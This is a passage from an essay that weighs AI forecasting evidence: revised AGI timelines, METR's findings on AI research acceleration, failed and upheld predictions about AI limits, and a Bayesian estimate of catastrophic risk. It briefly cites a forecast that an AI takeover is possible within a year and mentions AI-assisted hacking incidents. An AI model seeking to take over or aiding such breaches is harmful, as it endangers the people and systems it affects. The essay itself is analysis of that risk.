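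Several people moved their dates earlier after METR's study of Anthropic. In November, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the chance of a superintelligent system that could fully automate AI research in 2027 was a little under 50%. He contrasts this with a higher estimate from the AI Futures Project. He also reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months. Such rapid revisions may be a sensible response to new evidence, but they also show that the dates have little firm basis. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) records that Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland moved their dates later during 2025, then earlier in 2026.

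None of these forecasts depends on whether machines can make genuine decisions. Each milestone specifies what a system can do, at what cost, or whether a company would give up its engineers for it. Respondents who think machines can't decide have a reason to give a late date only if they expect this to limit performance. The closest thing to a missing capacity is research taste, the ability to pick questions worth pursuing, which the AI Futures Project measures and extrapolates. Halstead cites preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts' research taste on tasks with checkable answers. But OpenAI's staff still think they are better than their agents at choosing promising directions, though one doubted that this would last.

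Misuse and badly specified tasks can cause serious harm before any system reaches the milestones, so the milestones don't show when disaster will happen. The break-in at Hugging Face happened in 2026.

### Which predictions have held

If current systems only reproduce familiar patterns, and this limits what they can achieve, they should do well at tasks that resemble their training data but fail at long tasks that keep producing surprises, and their time horizons should level off. If they can choose actions by their expected results, their time horizons should keep growing, and the ability should carry over to unfamiliar and messy work. Both sets of predictions have been partly correct so far.

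Several predictions about the limits of AI have failed. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute survey, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and domain experts an 8.6% chance, that AI would achieve a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad as early as it did, in July 2025 (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). Barandiaran and Almendros's claim about unnoticed mistakes has also failed, as has any reading of LeCun's error formula that rules out tasks lasting several hours.

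Even people who expected fast progress have sometimes underestimated it. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) says she forecast in January that the longest 50% horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. When Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February, she thought her forecast was much too low. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration at Anthropic.

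Some forecasts have also overestimated the pace of progress. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalls that there had been reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress, which might have brought an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of a little over two hours. The AI Futures Project estimates that events have moved at 70 to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. Naam estimates that the original scenario's figure for the length of real tasks AI can do was more than a hundred times too high.

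Some claims about the limits of current AI systems have held so far. Karpathy said in October 2025 that agents could not match a good employee across ordinary office work, and they still can't. OpenAI's researchers still credit people with most of the main ideas behind its latest models. Current systems are still much better at tasks where a computer can check the answer, as Sutton and LeCun would expect. But these claims are about particular abilities, and the people who made them mostly expect researchers to overcome the limits.

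Gebru and Bender (2026), writing in the Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review, dispute how impressive the successes are. They argue that the year's hacking incidents reflected poor security and that AI's mathematical results were less novel than they looked. Both points may be right, but the hacks still succeeded, and a proof can require many correct steps without being novel.

How much this record should change *q* depends on how likely it was under each view. Suppose someone starts with *q* = 0.2 and thinks today's performance on long software tasks had a 90% chance of appearing if present methods can support goal-directed decisions, and a 30% chance if they can't. By Bayes' rule, their new *q* is (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3), or about 0.43. With the conditional risks used earlier, the total risk rises from 3.6% to 5.4%.

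A sceptic can reply that a mere pattern-matcher was just as likely to perform this well, so *q* stays at 0.2. But that reply makes the sceptic's position less reassuring. If a system that can't decide does as well at long tasks as one that can, it can probably also do about as much damage, except where the danger depends on the system having goals of its own. The risk if systems can't decide should then be closer to the risk if they can. If it is 8% instead of 2%, the total risk at *q* = 0.2 is 8.4%, the same as the original estimate at *q* = 0.8.
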